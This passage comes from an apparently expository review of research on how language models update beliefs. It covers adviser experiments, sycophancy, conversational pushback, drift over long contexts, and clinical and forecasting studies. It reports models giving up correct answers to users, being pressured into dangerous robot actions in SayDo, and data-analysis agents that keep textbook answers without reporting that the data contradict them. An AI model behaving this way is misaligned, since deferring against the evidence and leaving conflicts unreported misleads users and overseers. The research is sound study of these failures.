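The same two answers can therefore count as a large update, a modest one or a reversal, depending on how the update is measured. The estimate with the most weight moved furthest on average in 14 of the 15 configurations, and the unweighted average moved least.

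The output format can also change the measured update. Jhang asked GPT-4o mini, an older model, for the five weighted estimates as a bare JSON object, a format that programs can read easily. Averaged over the two wordings, the model's directional movement was 21.6 points when it gave a single number, 13.2 with the ordinary five-estimate format and 6.7 with JSON. Switching from a single number to the ordinary format reduced GPT-4.1 mini's movement slightly more than GPT-4o mini's, but switching to JSON reduced it almost no further.

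### A choice

A choice changes only when a belief crosses a threshold set by the cost of each mistake. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile if the probability of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. New evidence that raises the probability from 30% to 60% leaves the choice unchanged, while a rise from 8% to 10% reverses it. Someone who sees only the choices would miss the large update and might mistake the small one for a large one.

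The question can also change the belief it is meant to measure. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested six small open models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on 200 cases. They first asked for a probability alone, then for a probability and a decision together, with the costs included. The evidence was the same, but when the models answered without written reasoning, their probabilities shifted by roughly 16 to 24 points beyond random variation. A study that asked for the prior alone but the posterior alongside a decision would wrongly count this shift as a response to evidence.

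Between a quarter and a half of these models' decisions also contradicted the probability stated in the same response. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced this to 5–8% for three of the six models.

Researchers with access to token probabilities can measure how likely a model is to pick each option when it makes a choice, as well as which option it picks. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) uses these probabilities in a simulated study of demand. Asking the model to state its choice probabilities produced a markedly different demand curve (the relationship between price and purchases).

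### What users and programs act on

The best way to measure a model's belief depends on how its answer is used. A chatbot user sees the text that the model writes after any reasoning, so a number stated in that text is the closest match. If the text contains only a word such as "unlikely", the user has to decide what number it means. A program that sorts messages may use token probabilities directly, while an agent that orders a test or sends an alert acts on a choice.

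The distinction may matter less for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 questions about each case. They found that in the best models, one stated probability predicted the other answers almost as well as all the remaining answers combined, with over 90% of their above-chance performance. Weaker models' stated probabilities were less predictive, and their decisions also depended on how the question described the stakes. They often needed a higher probability before acting when the question framed the action as a bet than when it described the same stakes as penalties for error.

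How much information is missing from a stated number also depends on the subject. In the earlier study of medical diagnosis by Yamin and colleagues, adding the model's decision reduced the error in predicting heart disease by an average of 16%, but reduced the error in predicting the causes of fever by only 2%.

The measured probability also depends on which conversation it comes from. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in those probabilities came from differences in the reasoning. In Jhang's experiment, each posterior came from a new conversation, whereas a user's follow-up question comes in a conversation that still contains the model's earlier answer. Some of the change Jhang measured may therefore come from starting a new conversation,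 which would not happen when a user adds a fact to an existing one.

The slopes that Imran and colleagues measured are further from ordinary use. They come from models without instruction tuning continuing a text, whereas most users and programs get answers from models that have had more training and often reason in writing first. The slopes are therefore weak evidence that a deployed assistant will under-update.

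## When the evidence is another person's word

Much of the evidence a deployed assistant receives is assertion. A user says that an answer is wrong, a news site makes a claim, or another AI agent reports a result. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the source is right, and the assistant usually lacks that information.

### What an assertion is worth

Suppose a question has two possible answers and an adviser names the correct one 70% of the time. The adviser is then 2.33 times (0.7/0.3) as likely to name an answer if it is correct as if it is wrong. This is the same likelihood ratio as for one red chip from Edwards's bags. A model that is 80% sure of its own answer has odds of 4 to 1. If the adviser agrees, the odds rise to 9.3 to 1, or 90%. If the adviser disagrees, they fall to 1.7 to 1, or 63%, so the model should become less sure but keep its answer. It should switch only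 if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. An adviser who is right 50% of the time is no better than guessing and should have no effect.

This calculation assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, in which case both would be right on 56% of questions. If the two learned from the same data and are both right on 65%, agreement should raise the model's confidence only to 81%, and disagreement should lower it only to 75%. Likewise, a user who makes the same claim four times has mostly supplied one piece of evidence, although persistence may give some indication of how sure the user is.

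### Stubborn and over-responsive at once

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, gave language models this problem in two steps. First, Google's Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions with two options each, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The researchers calculated its confidence from token probabilities, adjusted to match how often the model was right. A second prompt repeated the question and described another language model, including its stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. This adviser agreed with Gemma, disagreed or gave no visible answer. The prompt also either showed Gemma its own first answer or replaced it with "xx". Researchers can't hide a person's first answer in this way, because people remember what they said.

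The adviser was fictitious, but the researchers stated its accuracy in the prompt, so they could calculate the correct posterior. When the first answer was hidden, disagreement moved Gemma's confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule required, and agreement moved it 1.1 times as far. These ratios compare changes in percentage points, not weights of evidence. In the example above, they would lower the model's confidence from 80% to 37% after disagreement, causing it to switch answers wrongly, and raise it to 91% after agreement.

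Gemma also treated very weak advice as strong. The table shows how confident it had to be at first to resist a disagreement half the time. The last column gives the likelihood ratio that would bring that confidence down to 50%.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Correct likelihood ratio | A Bayesian resists above | Gemma resisted half the time at | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 77% | 3.3 |
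| 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 92% | 11.5 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 70% | 96% | 24 |

The first row shows the clearest error, because the prompt described 50% as random chance. It also included the fact that the adviser had trained on the same dataset. If Gemma inferred from this that their mistakes overlapped, it should have updated even less than the researchers' benchmark wherever its confidence exceeded the adviser's accuracy.

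The same model changed its answer after 39% of disagreements when its first answer was visible, compared with 85% when it was hidden. Even without advice, seeing its own answer left the model's confidence 21 points too high, although the answer added no new information. After subtracting this boost, Kumaran and colleagues found that disagreement still shifted Gemma's confidence twice as far as it should have.

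The two errors can cancel. The next table shows, in percentage points, how far the average final confidence in the first answer was from the Bayesian value.

| Model | Disagreement, answer hidden | Disagreement, answer visible | No advice, answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | −30 | +9 | +21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −34 | +1 | +14 |
| GPT-4o | −31 | −25 | +14 |

All three models made the same two errors, but a researcher who tested only disagreement with the answer visible would conclude that Gemma 3 27B was almost perfectly Bayesian on average, that the smaller Gemma model updated slightly too little, and that GPT-4o updated far too much.

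Gemma 3 12B seems to stick with a visible answer because the answer is its own. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model, Gemma changed it about as often as when the answer was hidden. Gemma also did not simply copy what it saw, since it changed 75% of the wrong answers that the researchers substituted for its own on very easy questions. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also tended to keep its visible answers. It switched after 36% of disagreements when it could see its answer and 82% when it could not. The researchers could not measure o1-preview's confidence.

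Kumaran and colleagues also tested a limited form of transfer. They fitted an equation to Gemma 3 12B's behaviour on four-option factual questions, using separate terms for initial confidence, advice and the visibility of the first answer. The same equation closely predicted the model's confidence on mathematics problems. The errors therefore carried over to a new subject, but the task format stayed the same. In an ordinary chat, a model's earlier answers stay visible, nobody states the user's accuracy, and the user often gives reasons.

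### Deference to the user

An adviser in a prompt also differs from the user. Training on human ratings may teach models to agree with their users, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. But a user's opinion may be evidence, so a model that moves towards it is not necessarily being sycophantic.

Atwell and colleagues separate the weight a model gives to anyone's opinion from the extra weight it gives to the user's. They ask the model for a probability after some evidence, then add that a named third person believes the outcome will occur, and finally replace the name with "I". The questions are about how an unfinished conversation will end, whether an action is moral, and whether it is socially acceptable in a particular country.

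A third person's opinion raised GPT-4o mini's odds for the outcome by 38% on average, and making it the user's opinion raised them by a further 8%. Without the third-person comparison, the whole increase would have looked like sycophancy. A third person's opinion lowered Llama 3.2 3B's odds by 8%, but the user's opinion raised them by 87%. Claude Haiku 4.5's odds changed little in either case, by 9% and then 7%.

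Giving the user's word more weight than a third person's is an error only if the user is no better informed. This is a fair assumption in the experiment, where the two differ only by a name. In real use, people often know more than a stranger would about their own symptoms, code or workplace.

Atwell and colleagues also measured whether the user's opinion took models further from Bayes' rule. The overall effect was small and inconsistent, but it combined two large, opposing effects. The user's opinion increased GPT-4o mini's error by about 10 points when the model had over-updated and reduced it by about the same amount when the model had under-updated. Much of this follows arithmetically, since raising a probability that is already too high must increase its error. The benchmark is also the correct posterior for the evidence alone, so even a justified response to the user's opinion counts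 as a departure from Bayes' rule.

The third-person comparison also helps check attempts to reduce sycophancy. After Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on its most consistent probabilities, the extra effect of an opinion coming from the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12 in log odds. But the effect of a third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the total effect of the user's opinion fell only from 1.16 to 0.78. The gap narrowed largely because the model began deferring to third parties as well.

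### Pushback in conversation

Several groups have tested models in more realistic conversations, mostly with scripted users. Models differ widely in how often they abandon correct answers. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested small models on questions they answered correctly even when the order of the options changed. Pushback with no information changed 39% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, 11% of Mistral 7B's and 1% of Gemma 2 9B's. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), DeepSeek kept only 57% to 69% of its correct answers, depending on how the user challenged them.

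Newer models give way less often. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) tested about 60 models on nine scripted scenes. In each, a user pressed the same demand over four turns, for example by insisting with growing contempt that 5 × 9 is 54. Models gave way in 22% of runs on the first three scenes and 34% on the other six, and more capable models did so less often (the correlations were −0.64 and −0.69). But only two scenes were about facts. In others, the user wanted a fake doctor's note or approval for a bad plan. A model that apologises for warning a student not to leave nursing school has given up its position, but its belief that leaving is a mistake may not have changed. Parikh also chose the six later scenes because models disagreed on them, so the 34% figure does not estimate how often models give way in ordinary use.

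A model's apology is a poor sign that its belief has changed, even when the dispute is about facts. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) covers 2,310 scenarios in which a user disagrees with a model, and scores apologies separately from changes to the model's claim. Parikh notes that most of the time when a model apologized, it maintained its claim.

A model can also recognize that a claim is false and fail to say so. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gave seven models false statements in five languages. When a student or professor asked for reading on a false statement, the models challenged it in 65% of replies. Most models did so less often than when the user asked directly whether the statement was true. They also challenged claims from a textbook less often than claims from a friend. A Bayesian would differ in the same direction, since textbooks are usually more reliable,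 and the result fits Jhang's finding that "someone said" weakens a sentence's effect. But the source matters much less if a model can recognize that the statement is false, and a polite reply that doesn't correct the error is then a failure of communication more than of updating.

Models can also stick to their earlier answers in conversation. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), models answered questions about videos while receiving clues over several turns. When a new clue contradicted their previous answer, 14 open models repeated that answer 29% to 65% of the time, and four frontier models did so 15% to 29% of the time. Telling one of the open models to ignore its earlier answers did not help. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar tendency to stick to visible answers, and here the repetition is clearly an error because the clue ruled the answer out.

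Results from chat may not predict what a model does when it acts. *SayDo* (2026) studied dangerous instructions that a model had at first declined to follow. Further pressure led to the dangerous action in 10% of chat episodes and 22% of episodes in which the model controlled a robot step by step. The study measured refusals rather than beliefs, and results varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT models never gave in across 1,131 episodes with pushback, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave in during about half of the robot episodes in which it had first declined.

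### The user's unknown reliability

These conversations show errors in both directions that Kumaran and colleagues found. The sizes of the errors are much harder to compare, because the adviser's stated accuracy in the laboratory determines how much the model should update, and a scripted user has no stated accuracy. Researchers therefore usually count every abandoned correct answer as a mistake.

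Testing a model by objecting only to its correct answers can penalise a sensible policy. Suppose that a model is right on 80% of a set of questions with two options, and that its users object to 70% of its wrong answers but only 10% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they object to 140 of the 200 wrong ones and 80 of the 800 right ones. An objection then has a likelihood ratio of 7 against the answer and lowers the model's confidence from 80% to 36%, so it should switch. In the test, the same policy would make the model abandon every correct answer, even though switching is the best policy with its real users.

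This defence doesn't cover a model that changes its answer to 5 × 9 from 45 to 54, because no plausible user is reliable enough to justify that change. It works best for questions on which the model is unsure and users tend to know more. To tell a good policy from excessive deference, researchers would have to challenge right and wrong answers, each as often as real users do.

### Drift over long conversations

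Arguments and documents can also change a model's stated positions when nobody corrects a particular answer. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two opposing positions, gave them a long task, and then asked again. In some tasks, another language model debated with them or tried to persuade them over ten rounds. In others, the models read political texts or did research online. The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed.

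| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% | 73% | 14% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 27% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 38% | 12% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24% | 24% | 7% | 5% |

The first two columns cover moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests, and the last two cover political questions. The type of task therefore does not explain the whole difference. The largest change after reading was 27%, for Grok 4. A change of position can also be a small move across the midpoint, but GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points on a scale from 0 to 100 after debates, so many of its changes were not small.

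Geng and colleagues also tested behaviour, such as which tool a model chose when each choice implied a position. After debates, GPT-5's actions changed less often than its stated positions (41% versus 55%), while Claude Sonnet 4's actions changed more often than its stated positions (40% versus 25%). In longer persuasion attempts, stated positions mostly changed in the early rounds, but actions kept changing.

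Nobody knows the correct posterior for a moral dilemma, so these figures cannot show directly that models moved too far. Two other results suggest a problem with how the models update. First, reading consistently moved models towards the politics of the text. A rational reader who knows that a book is conservative expects it to contain conservative arguments, and should move only if those arguments are better or worse than expected. Second, removing up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to a question did not consistently reduce the change. The models may therefore have been responding more to the text's general slant than to its evidence. But Geng and colleagues chose the sentences by similarity of meaning, which may miss some relevant arguments.

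### The order of the arguments

Order effects can reveal an error even when the strength of the evidence is unknown. If the order carries no information, a Bayesian should reach the same conclusion from the same evidence in any order.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Language models played the court and decided after each of three rounds of evidence whether to convict. The evidence most favourable to the prosecution came first in one version and last in the other. By the third round, the models had seen the same evidence in both versions.

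The models convicted significantly more often when the strongest prosecution evidence came first. This was true of large and small models, even when they were prompted to follow Bayes' rule. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a primacy effect, in which early evidence keeps too much influence and models discount later evidence that contradicts it.

As in the game with four buttons, a prior weight above 1 would produce this pattern. Suppose a court starts at a 50% probability of guilt and hears one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 for guilt and an equally strong one for innocence. A Bayesian returns to 50% in either order. A court with a prior weight of 1.2 ends at 57% if the evidence of guilt comes first and at 43% if it comes last. With a prior weight of 0.6, the later evidence has more influence, and the court ends at 37% and 63% respectively.

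The primacy effect is the opposite of the base-rate neglect that Kawada and Kellis measured on arithmetic problems. One possible reason is that the simulated courts gave a verdict after every round, which may have made them less likely to change it, just as Gemma was less likely to change answers it could see. Asking for a verdict only at the end would test this.

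## When prior knowledge and the supplied data disagree

In most laboratory tasks, the researcher either states the prior in the prompt or measures it just before presenting the evidence. A deployed model usually gets its prior from training. A model that analyses a biologist's data file has been trained on a great deal of text about the genes in it, but has no instructions on how much weight to give that prior knowledge relative to the data. Researchers have seen models drop a strong prior almost entirely, much as people do when they neglect base rates, and have also seen models keep a prior despite evidence against it.

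### Fifty facts about health and lifespan

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches datasets for surprising results. A language model proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it, and gives its belief before and after seeing the result. The system treats a large change of belief as a sign that similar hypotheses are worth testing, so a bad posterior would misdirect the search.

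In a February 2026 update, researchers tested whether GPT-4o could produce a good posterior by itself. Their system measures a belief by asking the model many times whether a hypothesis is true and counting the answers. For the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan, this gave a prior of 0.96. After the researchers showed the model 25 facts that supported the hypothesis and 25 that contradicted it, the belief fell to 0.51, as if the model had started with no opinion.

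Balanced evidence should have left the belief near its starting point. If each opposing fact is as strong as a supporting one, the likelihood ratios cancel and the prior odds stay at 24 to 1. The log likelihood ratio in Grether's equation is then zero, so the answer depends only on the prior weight. A fall to 0.51 implies a prior weight of about 0.01.

The system's explicit Bayesian combination gave 0.74, which also differs from what Bayes' rule gives for two rival claims. The method pools the model's answers from before and after the evidence, in effect averaging the two. There were 30 answers each time, nearly all "true" before and about half "true" after. Adding one "true" and one "false" to represent a neutral start gives about 46 "true" answers out of 62, or 74%. By Grether's standard, 0.74 still implies a prior weight of only 0.33.

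How wrong GPT-4o was also depends on whether it treated the facts as a fair sample of research. The researchers had chosen them to balance, so the balance gave no information about whether the hypothesis was true. A model that treated them as a fair sample could infer that a true hypothesis would have produced far more support than opposition, and so lower its belief. A model could also read the question as being about the experiments alone, because the system's standard prompt calls for a judgment "based on the available evidence from prior experiments".

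One hypothesis and one 2024 model are weak evidence of a general tendency. But *MedClarify* (2026), which describes a system that asks patients follow-up questions, reports a related problem. Adding a patient's answer to the case description did not guarantee that the model's confidence would follow the evidence, so the designers added a separate step that applies Bayes' rule.

### Data files that contradict the textbook

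*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) found the opposite error in AI agents that write and run code to analyse biological data. The agents answered 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published studies. Each question came with a study's data on gene activity in individual cells. One asked which of four genes had identified endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1, a standard marker for these cells.

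Zhang and Li made three edited versions of each file. The first shuffled the data and renamed the cells but left the evidence intact. The second removed the evidence, in this case by deleting PECAM1. The third reversed the evidence by swapping the values of PECAM1 and another gene, PAX7, so that the data supported PAX7. For every question, they chose in advance a statistic that shows which answer the data support, then recalculated it on each edited file to confirm that the edit had worked.

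Shuffling and renaming changed the agents' answers no more often than rerunning the agents did. Agents using Anthropic's Claude models answered 95% of questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data, so a high score was poor evidence that they had used the files.

Zhang and Li's alternative is evidence-grounded accuracy, the share of runs that meet all of these conditions:

- The agent answers correctly on the original data.
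- When the evidence is missing, it changes its answer or reports that the data cannot decide.
- When the evidence points elsewhere, it gives the answer that the data now support.

The Claude agents scored 41%. On the tendon question, all 16 runs were correct with the original data, but only three met the other conditions. With PECAM1 deleted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the gene was not in the file and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

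| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Haiku, the least accurate model, has the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead comes from cases where evidence was missing and it changed its answer but didn't report the gap. Under a stricter version of the measure that requires agents to report missing evidence, every agent scores between 17% and 28%.

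To test whether prior knowledge caused the problem, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions and their data. The measurements stayed the same, so an agent could still work out the answer, but it could no longer recall what each gene does.

| Claude agents, ten gene questions | Real names | Hidden names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
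| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

The agents could therefore analyse the reversed data well enough to follow them, but often did not follow them when the real names were shown. The GPT agents showed the same change. Hiding names also removes other clues to meaning, so Zhang and Li do not call prior knowledge the only cause.

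The researchers also gave the agents four genetics problems with synthetic data, where training offered little guide to the answer. Few answers were precise enough to pass. But when they reversed the data, the Claude agents' answers changed to match 53% of the time, about as often as repeated runs on identical data agreed with each other (47%). The agents had no strong prior competing with the data, so the main limit seems to have been the quality of their analysis.

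### Is keeping the textbook answer a mistake?

In one reversed file, the gene for rhodopsin, the light-sensitive pigment of the eye's rod cells, appeared far more active in cone cells. Claude Sonnet 5 found this, concluded that the gene's column was probably mislabelled, and answered "rods" from known biology, as a good biologist might.

Bayes' rule can support this choice. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure of the textbook answer and thinks that one file in 200 has its labels swapped in this way. The reversed pattern then has a probability of 1/200 if the textbook is right, because only a swap could produce it, and is almost certain if the textbook is wrong. Seeing the pattern lowers the odds in favor of the textbook from 999:1 to about 5:1, which leaves the agent 83% sure of rods. An agent that started out only 90% sure should fall to about 4% and switch.

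Keeping the remembered answer is therefore defensible for a famous marker gene, but not for a half-remembered result about which cells become more common in a disease. Agents showed little sign of making this distinction. They followed 67% of the reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in cell-type proportions, compared with 61% of all reversals.

Zhang and Li object that the agents doubt data only when the data contradict the expected answer. This selective doubt can be reasonable, because a surprising measurement is more likely to be an error than an expected one. Failing to report the conflict is harder to defend. In most runs where the agents kept the original answer, they never mentioned a conflict, although they rarely claimed that the data fully supported their choice. Someone who gives an agent a data file needs to know if the data contradict the textbook, regardless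 of which is wrong.

The wording of some questions also favours the textbook answer. The tendon question asks which gene a study used, and editing a copy of the study's data does not change which gene it used. Evidence-grounded accuracy is based on which answers the agents choose, so it can miss changes in belief. After Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence, the Claude agents still received 77% of the benchmark's credit, but their average stated confidence fell from 90 to 69 out of 100.

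### New findings about patients

In 2023, *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* compared a language model with 553 clinicians on five short medical cases. The model and the clinicians estimated the probability of a disease before a test and after each possible result. The median answers for pneumonia follow.

| | Reference range | Model | Clinicians |
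|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 25–42% | 72% | 80% |
| After a positive result | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| After a negative result | 10–19% | 25% | 50% |

The midpoints of the reference ranges imply that a positive result multiplies the odds by about 2.5 and a negative one divides them by about 3. The model's medians imply factors of about 7 and 8, so it over-updated in both directions, starting from a prior that was already too high. These errors compound after a positive result. They partly cancel after a negative one, and there the model came much closer to the reference range than the clinicians did.

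More recent studies use script concordance testing, a method from medical education. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis, adds a finding, and asks how much more or less likely the diagnosis has become. Answers are scored against those of a panel of doctors. In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, McCoy, Swamy and colleagues (2025) gave models 750 such questions. GPT-4o scored highest, at 63.6%, ahead of the reasoning model o1-preview at 58.5%. The models often matched medical students but not senior residents or fully trained physicians. AusDoc's news report on such tests, *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test*, attributes the shortfall to overconfidence.

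Agreement with doctors is an imperfect standard. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021) found that practitioners overestimated the probability of disease both before and after tests, as the clinicians in the pneumonia case did. A model that updated correctly could score lower for disagreeing with them.

In *ER-Reason*, Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025) wrote questions of this kind from real emergency-room notes and presented the findings in stages. Models and physicians rated how each finding changed the probability of a diagnosis, from −2 to +2, with 0 meaning no change. Agreement with the physicians' consensus was between 0.65 and 0.69 for seven of the eight models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models did not all err in the same direction. With reasoning mode on, GPT-5.2 gave a nonzero rating on 323 of 787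 questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 737, though the two agreed with the physicians about equally well.

Reasoning mode did not improve these ratings for GPT-5.2 or Claude. But when Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 standardized cases in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, reasoning models scored highest. Mehandru and colleagues take this as a sign that the advantage of reasoning may not extend beyond textbook problems. However, o1-preview also trailed GPT-4o on McCoy and colleagues' questions, which came from existing teaching materials, so the task of rating an update may matter more than how realistic the notes are. To separate these effects, researchers would have to present the same cases both as tidy summaries and as real notes.

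Mehandru and colleagues also found that the models' leading diagnosis became less accurate as findings accumulated, which they attribute to early mistakes carrying forward. That may be only part of the explanation, since seven of the eight models chose the right final diagnosis more often when they received findings in stages than when they received them all at once with a shorter description of the patient.

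### A patient's earlier risk score

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) used real intensive-care records from 2,000 patients. Its main model, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, repeatedly estimated each patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours. Zeng and Zhang then held the model's previous estimate fixed and edited the latest breathing measurements. Strong signs of deterioration raised the estimate by 45 points on average, while matching signs of improvement lowered it by 26.

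The starting estimate limits how far a probability can rise or fall. Zeng and Zhang adjusted for this, and the difference remained for moderate and strong evidence. The difference may be justified, because a deterioration may be stronger evidence than an improvement of the same size. But it fits a wider tendency towards caution. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (2026), a study of a complication of brain haemorrhage, a model slightly overestimated the risk in later phases and classified patients as low-risk much less often than specialists did.

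Zeng and Zhang also kept the patient's current data fixed and changed only the earlier risk estimate in the prompt. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 points. The change should be zero if the current record already contains everything relevant, but the earlier estimate deserves some weight if it summarises information no longer available to the model. A Bayesian who accepted the earlier estimate as the prior and found the current data uninformative would raise the new estimate by the full 80 points.

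Actual outcomes suggest that Qwen3-8B relied too much on its earlier estimates. Showing it the previous estimate made the new one less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. For all eight models in the study, accuracy fell more often than it rose. However, Qwen3-8B could barely predict ventilation, ranking a higher-risk case above a lower-risk one only about 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. These results are therefore weak evidence of how a model that is good at the task would behave.

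How quickly a model moves towards the right diagnosis also depends on the evidence it receives. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) followed 181 cases and found that evidence prioritised in hindsight raised the probability of the correct diagnosis by an average of about 30 percentage points over the first three steps. Evidence gathered without hindsight, which often had less diagnostic value, raised it more gradually. Slow revision may therefore reflect weak evidence rather than a model's tendency to update too little. But *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a greater tendency to revise a diagnosis after investigations was often associated with better performance.

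### Base rates about men and women

Some base rates are awkward to state. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated an experiment in which a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated how likely each was to be the doctor, were told that one of them had performed surgery, and estimated again. Their updated estimates were close to what Bayes' rule gives from their own numbers. Yet the models condemned a hypothetical person who reasoned the same way, more strongly than people had in the original study.

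The reasoning half of this experiment is a weak test of whether models use base rates. In at least 99% of trials, the models said that no nurses perform surgery. If that is so, anyone who performs surgery must be the doctor, and the share of doctors who are men doesn't affect the answer. The order of the questions also affected the results. When Claude first estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, all 210 of its final answers were exactly 100%. When it made those estimates last, its median answer was 95%.

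### What decides which error appears

Recognisable names have the clearest effect, because Zhang and Li's agents worked with the same measurements whether or not they could see the names. The evidence on the strength of prior knowledge is less consistent. Sonnet answered the most questions without data and followed reversed data least often, while Haiku answered the fewest and followed reversed data most often. Across individual runs, however, the Claude agents followed reversed data slightly more often when they had answered correctly without data (62%) than when they had not (57%). A correct answer is only a rough sign of strong knowledge, since an agent can also guess or rule out the other options.

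Zhang and Li also repeated the experiment with an extra option stating that the data were insufficient. The Claude agents never chose it when the evidence was intact, but they chose it in 57% of runs when the evidence was missing. Credit for the original answer in the missing-evidence runs fell from 77% to 31%, so much of the apparent preference for that answer had come from forcing a choice. On reversed data, credit for the original answer fell only from 30% to 21%.

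Differences in presentation may also explain why GPT-4o abandoned its belief about health while the agents often kept theirs about genes. GPT-4o received fifty plain statements about the claim it had to judge. The agents had to extract the evidence from a data file, and they could answer most of the questions without opening it. The models also differed, so testing this explanation would require giving one model the same evidence in both forms.

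Many laboratory tasks, such as ProteinWorld, avoid the conflict by using invented material. Hiding gene names does the same for real data, and with the names hidden, the Claude agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs. A developer who ran only that test would have badly overestimated how often the agents would follow the same evidence when the real names were shown.

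## Updating forecasts on news

Forecasting is the real-world task where a model's updating is easiest to observe, because models state probabilities, articles are dated, and the outcome eventually becomes known. But nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a news article, so researchers must judge a revision against another forecaster's revision or against what happened. The same revision can look too small by one standard and too large by the other.

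### From question to outcome

A test usually starts with a question that will have a clear answer, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates in September. The model estimates the probability. A search system then retrieves articles published before a set date, and the model reads them and revises its estimate. Once the bank has decided, the researchers can score both forecasts.

A forecast may need revising even when no new articles appear. For example, the probability that two countries will sign a treaty by June should fall if nothing has happened by late May. A model may also revise its forecast because its interpretation of the question has changed. In an example from *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), an agent learned that only events after the question opened counted, and reconsidered whether an earlier high still qualified.

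Many studies don't collect a forecast before the model reads the news. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models summaries of 30 articles per question and found that the best ones came close to the accuracy of a typical human crowd but not that of experts. Each forecast was a separate request, with no earlier forecast for comparison. The results therefore don't show how much the news improved the forecasts, since a model could have been just as accurate before reading it.

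Researchers who have a model's forecasts from before and after the news still need a standard for judging the change. They have used the combined forecast of a human crowd, the price on a prediction market (where a contract pays $1 if the event happens), and the outcome. Suppose a model moves from 40% to 55%. It moved too little compared with a crowd that moved from 40% to 70%, but too much compared with a market that moved from 40% to 50%. If the event doesn't happen, any increase looks like a mistake, but events with a 55% chance fail to happen almost half the time, so outcomes are informative only over many questions. Tests of whether a model's revisions are predictable, such as the Martingale Score, don't require choosing a standard.

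### Small models against the crowd

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, used crowd forecasts as their standard. Their benchmark, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs of a yes-or-no question and a news item. The questions come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, and each had at least 100 forecasts. The researchers took new comments under a question as a sign that something might have changed. They searched for articles from the week before each comment and kept the one closest to it in meaning.

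Yuan and colleagues asked each model for a forecast as of the day a question opened. In a separate run, they gave the model a news article's title and headline and asked for a forecast as of the article's date. They then compared the difference between the two forecasts with the change in the crowd's forecast. They tested six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Three were DeepSeek-R1 models trained to reason before answering, and three were related models without that training. They concluded that models often move in the right direction but by far too little.

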